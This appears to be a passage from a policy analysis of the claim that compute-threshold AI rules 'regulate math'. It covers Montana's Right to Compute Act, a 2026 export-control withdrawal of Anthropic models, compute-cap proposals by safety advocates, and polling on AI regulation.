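Togelius's "freedom to compute" has had a more lasting effect. In April 2025 Governor Greg Gianforte of Montana signed the Right to Compute Act, the first state law of its type. State Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored it, and the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state, campaigned for it. Under the act, any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This test is close to the strict scrutiny that Paradis wants courts to apply to rules on language models.

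The sponsors based the right to compute on the protections for property and speech in Montana's constitution, not on the claim that AI is mathematics. Supporters contrasted the law with SB 1047 and a Virginia bill on high-risk AI, both of which governors had vetoed. The law also requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to write a policy for managing the risks. It therefore regulates a use of AI while protecting the technology, as Andreessen had asked in January 2024.

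It is uncertain how much regulation the act would block. A compute cap would clearly restrict the use of computers, and a judge would have to decide whether the state needed it. A rule that only required a report is less obviously a restriction. Montana's legislature can also repeal the act or override it with a later law, and the act does not bind the federal government. A New Hampshire proposal would write a right to compute into the state constitution, where it would be harder to undo. Ohio lawmakers have also introduced a bill, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, has adopted a version. Few companies are likely to train a model with 10^26 operations in Montana, so for now the laws mostly serve to hinder future rules and give the slogan a legal form.

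### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It relented on 1 July, so customers lost the models for 19 days. The Biden order gave officials no power to do this. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General ask a court to act against a model, but no official acting alone could have removed one.

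The June action did not forbid any calculation, so "a ban on math" would have been the wrong description, as it was for the Biden order. But critics who call a model "math and code" had a better case than in 2023. The government used the same legal tool it had used against encryption software in the 1990s, and the Commerce Department had administered those rules too. The action also stopped a company from distributing software, which a reporting duty does not do.

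Techdirt wrote in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* that there were "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz as the administration began deciding which models companies could release. Techdirt is hostile to the two men, and its conclusion that they had cared about access and power all along is based partly on an interview with Jason Calacanis, an investor who doesn't work for their firm. Silence is also hard to prove. A more charitable reading is that they had always treated export controls as a separate matter. Andreessen had called chip controls against China "fair enough", and Casado thought they had done some good. But those controls kept American hardware from a rival, while this one took an American product away from its own customers.

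On 16 July, two weeks after the models returned, the firm reissued an older podcast in a summer series of repeats. The page for Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay 2025*, advertises a conversation with Sacks about the administration's approach to AI and "permissionless innovation". The reissue came two years to the day after Horowitz and Andreessen endorsed Trump on a podcast. The firm chose to promote the administration's record on permission in the month when Anthropic got its models back, though a repeat is not a statement about the withdrawal.

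Techdirt had also made the comparison before the withdrawal, in *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*, which responded to reports that the White House was considering a formal review of new models, possibly with the NSA in charge. The article cited Andreessen's suggestion that Biden's approach would bring a tyranny worse than any the communists and fascists of the 20th century had imagined, and noted that he was still telling podcast audiences how glad he was that Biden's "ruinous" attacks on AI were over. The order Trump signed on 2 June turned out to be voluntary. The export controls followed ten days later.

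Some critics of Biden-era rules applied the same standard to both presidents. Dean Ball attacked SB 1047 in early 2024 and then helped write Trump's first AI policy. Before the withdrawal, he wrote in a newsletter passage quoted by Techdirt that the path of federal policy on the most advanced models was "worse than the direction of AI policy under the Biden administration".

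## Whether talk of compute caps made the charge more believable

Andreessen and Horowitz had a motive to spread the phrase and an audience for it, and their opponents may have helped make it believable. Some of those who asked lawmakers for a reporting threshold had also published plans for a legal ceiling on training compute. A listener who knew about those plans could reasonably see the threshold as a first step toward a ceiling.

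### People who wanted both

Anthony Aguirre is the clearest case of someone who defended a compute threshold and also wanted a cap. In 2023 he published an essay calling for a binding international cap, with registration of large training runs as a step toward it. The institute he heads published a framework that year that would have required a national permit for training above 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the Biden order required only a report. In September 2024, while the institute was campaigning for SB 1047, he defended the 10^26 threshold in the report that ABC News carried.

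In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute also published a scorecard of plans for governing AI. Its *FLI Governance Scorecard Figure* (2023) gives Yudkowsky's "Shut it All Down" a tick in all 12 columns, one more than the institute's own plan or PauseAI's. An opponent could understandably read the high marks as an endorsement, though they are not one.

At least one supporter of reporting openly described it as a first step. Haggstrom (2023), a Swedish blog post titled *Ai fragan vad gora*, includes a passage in English that calls for registration of training runs "at minimum" and suggests the order's 10^26 as a suitable threshold. The passage adds that governments should demand more safeguards in future, "up to and including halting". Its author expected the result to be a de facto ban on sufficiently capable open models.

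SB 1047 had its own link to a stricter proposal, through one of its sponsors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) lists three co-sponsors: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research and advocacy group. Before the bill existed, that group, the Center for AI Safety, had proposed that the federal government regulate models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. That is a thousandth of the bill's threshold, and the group wanted officials to update it as algorithms improved, which in practice means lowering it.

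A writer known as 1a3orn included that proposal in a January 2024 catalogue, in a post carried by Ben's Bites (2024). The table gives the proposal's compute numbers.

| Group | Compute number | What would apply above it | Released model the catalogue names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10^23 | Duties that open models could not meet | Llama 2 |
| The Future Society | 10^23 | Ability to withdraw a released model | Llama 2 |
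| Center for AI Policy | 3 × 10^24 | No open release | Falcon 180B |
| StopAI | 10^23 | No such AI at all | None named |

The formula of six operations per parameter per token supports most of this. Meta trained each of the three sizes of Llama 2 on two trillion tokens. The versions with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters come to 1.6 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The smallest version, with seven billion, comes to 8.4 × 10^22 and would not have been covered. Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^24, just over the Center for AI Policy's number.

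1a3orn named these models as examples and gave no total. Epoch AI's counts for 2020 and 2025 imply that between 11 and about 324 models were above 10^23 operations in January 2024. Only StopAI's figure is a compute cap. The other three are thresholds, and the complaint was that nobody could meet the duties attached to them and still publish a model's weights.

A threshold and a cap also require the same information. A government has to know who owns the large clusters, who rents them, and how to count operations. The Biden order set out to identify the owners and renters and to settle the counting method. Opponents could therefore believe officials were honest about their aims and still think that having this information would make a cap easier to impose.

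### Why the charge might have come anyway

The argument on the other side is that Andreessen Horowitz would have opposed rules on powerful or open models whoever proposed them, because it had invested in AI companies that stood to lose from such rules. The firm has kept up its objections through several kinds of rule. Sinofsky and colleagues were still making them on the firm's podcast in July 2026, when the main federal scheme was voluntary and did not count operations.

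Critics of the 10^26 threshold could also have come up with the slogan without having heard of Aguirre's essay. The joke about matrix multiplication and the memory of the encryption fight were both older than the Biden order, and the slogan's premise is true whether or not anyone wants a cap.

The bills also contained real restrictions, which opponents could attack without guessing at the sponsors' further ambitions. The first version of SB 1047 could have made a developer delay training, and the final version could have kept a finished model off the market.

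Both accounts are plausible, but they make different predictions about whom opponents quoted, when the charge was most prominent, which rules it was made against, and how listeners reacted.

### What opponents cited

People who made the charge mostly cited the rule under discussion rather than proposals to cap compute. If those proposals had made the charge believable, we would expect its proponents to have cited them.

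In the week after Biden signed the order, Sinofsky wrote in Hardcore Software that it was a "premature and pessimistic political solution" and a case of regulatory capture. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *Now Biden Wants to Regulate AI* reprinted his passage about officials who feared that calculators would do arithmetic faster than people. Tech Newsday's *President Biden takes action on AI regulation* (2023) reported that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had compared compute thresholds to counting lines of code. The following March, Chilson (2024) told a House committee that the order imposed new burdens that Congress had never authorised.

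Critics of SB 1047 also argued from its text. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* objected that the new state office could charge developers fees and change the fine-tuning threshold as it liked. Techdirt's *SB 1047* called the bill's thresholds "inherently flawed" and noted that even GPT-4 fell below them. The a16z post *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* called the bill a regressive tax on innovation and argued that the state should regulate high-risk applications and malicious users instead.

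Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, mentioned that "well-funded groups" were lobbying for AI safety laws, but he argued that the bill should regulate finished systems and not the models inside them. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee then told him that the problem he had found by reading the bill closely came from a mistake in its definitions, and he added a note saying so.

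A few opponents used the advocates' own proposals. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) cited the Center for AI Safety's 10^23 figure. It also cited Gladstone AI, whose example thresholds appeared in the ceiling proposals, for suggesting that releasing open models far smaller than Llama 3 be made a felony. On X, Jeffries criticised Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and what he said was Hendrycks's 80% estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. But neither passage says the bill regulates mathematics. Pirate Wires predicted the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI", and Jeffries called SB 1047 a bill for control and centralisation.

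Andreessen comes closest to joining the two arguments. His June 2023 essay called AI math and code, and it also described the AI safety movement as an apocalypse cult that talked of airstrikes on data centres. The mention of airstrikes comes from Yudkowsky's call, published three months earlier, for a worldwide ceiling on compute. But Andreessen used it to discredit people who feared AI, and he had no compute threshold to attack yet. When he later accused officials of wanting to ban mathematics, he cited what he said officials had told him.

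On this test, cap proposals lent more credibility to the charge that safety groups wanted to end open-source AI than to the charge about mathematics. An ABC News article included both Horowitz's complaint about math and Aguirre's defence of the threshold. It did not mention that Aguirre had called for a cap, so it gave readers no way to connect that call with Horowitz's complaint.

The evidence is moderately good for essays and testimony, which people can still read, and poor for everything else. Much of the argument took place on X and in podcasts, and a speaker may have had a cap in mind without naming it. A stronger test would collect every post that used the phrase between, say, October 2023 and September 2024, and have two people independently record what each post cited.

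### When the charge was loudest

The dates are hard to interpret because advocates and legislators often acted at about the same time. *Taking control*, which called for a global compute cap, came out in October 2023, the same month Biden signed his order. The Center for AI Policy announced a model bill on 9 April 2024 (Zvi 2024, *RTFB*), a week after SB 1047's hearing in the Senate Judiciary Committee. If the phrase spread in the weeks that followed, either event could explain it.

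Two other periods are more useful, because advocates were calling for caps while critics had no prominent compute threshold from lawmakers to attack. In the spring of 2023 Yudkowsky published his essay in TIME, and the open letter for a six-month pause drew more than 33,000 signatures. The joke about matrix multiplication was already circulating, but it did not become a political charge until the order came that autumn. In November 2025 MIRI published the strictest proposal yet, which would restrict research as well as training. Andreessen's story next circulated widely in February 2026, when David Sacks used it in the government's quarrel with Anthropic.

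By contrast, Togelius, Sinofsky and Delangue published their objections within about a week of the order, and Horowitz complained about limits on math in the summer when SB 1047 was moving through the Assembly. The charge seems to have followed laws and orders much more closely than proposals for caps.

The joke of March 2023 was about licences for training and limits on chip sales, which people worried about AI had been discussing. So advocates may have prompted the joke, even though a president and a state senator gave it an audience.

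These dates cover only the prominent uses of the phrase, and nobody appears to have counted the rest. Comparing weekly counts of the phrase in an archive of X with the dates of bills and cap proposals would show whether smaller peaks followed the proposals too.

### Rules without cap advocates behind them

The encryption controls of the 1990s came from the government's own security agencies, and no outside movement was calling for a cap. They attracted much the same charge, since the State Department had at first required a licence even for Daniel Bernstein's paper containing equations. Opponents can therefore accuse a government of regulating mathematics even when no advocates are calling for caps. But the accusation was nearly accurate in that case, so the comparison doesn't show that people would have believed it about a mild reporting rule if nobody had talked about caps.

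The EU AI Act looks like a better comparison because it contains a compute threshold that is lower than the American one and triggers stronger duties. If the threshold alone provoked the charge, the charge should have been more common in Europe. An article attacking the act in The European Conservative objects to vague criteria such as "high impact capabilities", to the Commission's power to designate a model on its own, and to the effect on open-source projects, but none of these complaints is about arithmetic. Andreessen's remarks on Europe in Conversations with Tyler were much harsher than his remarks on Biden's order, but he did not mention math in them. He said the EU seemed "absolutely determined to ban everything", including capitalism, AI and energy.

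But Europe had cap advocates too. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard rated two drafts of the European law, and ABC News describes the institute as campaigning for AI safety rules around the world. So the EU had a lower threshold, heavier duties and some of the same advocates, yet the charge does not appear in these two attacks. This suggests that who objected explains the charge better than the threshold or the advocates do. The loudest opponents of the American rules were American investors who remembered the encryption cases, in a country where calling something speech can defeat a law.

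Two cases are too few to settle this. A larger comparison could include China, where advocates of a pause have no comparable public campaign. The Chinese government has considered using computing power to decide which models need safeguards, according to ABC News.

### What polls measure

No pollster appears to have asked people about a limit of 10^24 or 10^26 operations. The closest poll questions describe training by its size or by the kind of AI it would produce.

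| Poll | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, after the Biden order | Testing and monitoring of large training runs | 71% want it stronger, 10% call it undue restriction |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 64% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
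| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |

The first row is the closest to a question about thresholds. It comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*, a poll of 1,132 registered voters in which 69% supported the order and 15% opposed it. Another of the institute's polls, *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, found that 75% wanted the government to restrict what companies can do when they train models.

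The second row is the closest to a cap. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports the 64%, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) gives more detail on the same survey of 1,099 American adults, which ran from May to July 2023. The average answer was 4.64 on a scale from 1 to 7, not far above the midpoint of 4, so most people were in favor, but only mildly. People who saw AI as riskier were much more likely to support bans (correlation 0.64).

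Wording greatly affected the answers in that survey. The statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" got 71% agreement, and the opposite statement got 37%. The figures add up to 108%, which suggests that some people agreed with both. A slogan might change opinions held this loosely.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* reviewed some 28 surveys from that year and found that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. Fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue. Most voters had probably never heard of compute thresholds or the claim that they banned mathematics.

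The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offers a rough estimate of how much support the confusion could take away from safety standards. In June 2026 pollsters gave 1,007 likely voters pairs of policies to choose between. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a temporary ban on more powerful systems beat it by 63% to 17%. If the slogan convinced every voter that standards were really a ban, support might fall by about 15 points, to 63%, which is still a majority. The figure is only a guide, because a ban on dangerous AI sounds better than a ban on mathematics.

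Voters in that poll distinguished rules from bans when they had the choice. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements. Supporters of thresholds could find this encouraging, but it also suggests that opponents can gain by calling a rule a ban.

None of these polls tested the word "math". An experiment could do so by dividing people at random into four groups:

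1. a neutral description of a reporting threshold;
2. the same description, plus the claim that it regulates mathematics;
3. the same description, plus the fact that some supporters also want a legal cap;
4. the description with both additions.

Researchers would then ask everyone whether the rule bans mathematics and whether they support the rule. If cap proposals make the charge more believable, the claim should persuade more people in the fourth group than in the second. Detecting a ten-point difference between two groups takes about 400 people in each, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,600. With four groups, the experiment would need between 1,600 and 6,400 people. Showing that one effect is larger than another would take more people.

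The choice of sample could easily hide or create a difference of that size. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, asked the same questions of a nationally representative panel and of users of Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 66% on the panel and 57% on Prolific. They warned that a message might seem persuasive on Prolific but do worse with the general public. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland used a method that would suit this subject better. It gave 3,610 registered voters briefings and arguments for and against each proposal, including one for an international agency to regulate large AI projects, before asking what they thought.

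Even a good experiment on voters might miss the audience that mattered, because legislators and Governor Newsom decided the fate of SB 1047. Newsom complained in his veto message that the bill covered too few models.

### What advocates can answer

An advocate who thinks a large enough training run could kill everyone can answer the suggestion that talk of caps was bad tactics by saying that people are entitled to know what a campaigner ultimately wants. On this view, a campaigner who hides it deserves suspicion. Jeffries accused Hendrycks of concealing his real intentions toward open-source AI, and a quieter advocate would have been easier to accuse. This is a good defence of Aguirre's character, but his essay may still have harmed the threshold's reputation.

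Advocates can also say that a legislature that passes a filter has not agreed to a cap. California's record supports them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that SB 1047 created no state licensing regime, and lawmakers removed the clause that could have delayed training. However, one co-sponsor had earlier proposed a far lower threshold. Still, a promise that a rule is not a ban reassures people less when it comes from someone who wants a ban, so Wiener could make that promise more credibly than Aguirre.

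Their third reply is that opponents attacked moderate bills no matter what the bills said. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* pointed out that SB 1047's threshold excluded every model then released, including GPT-4, and that people who built on somebody else's model had no duties. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi, complained that critics were "crying wolf" by using similar rhetoric whatever a bill said. Andreessen's own statements are better evidence than either. He called the order's directives "quite benign" in January 2024 and said in July that it would set up a cartel, although the order had not changed. By his account, the meetings in May had alarmed him. But his January answer also counts against the third reply, because he had recognized then that the order was moderate and given it credit.
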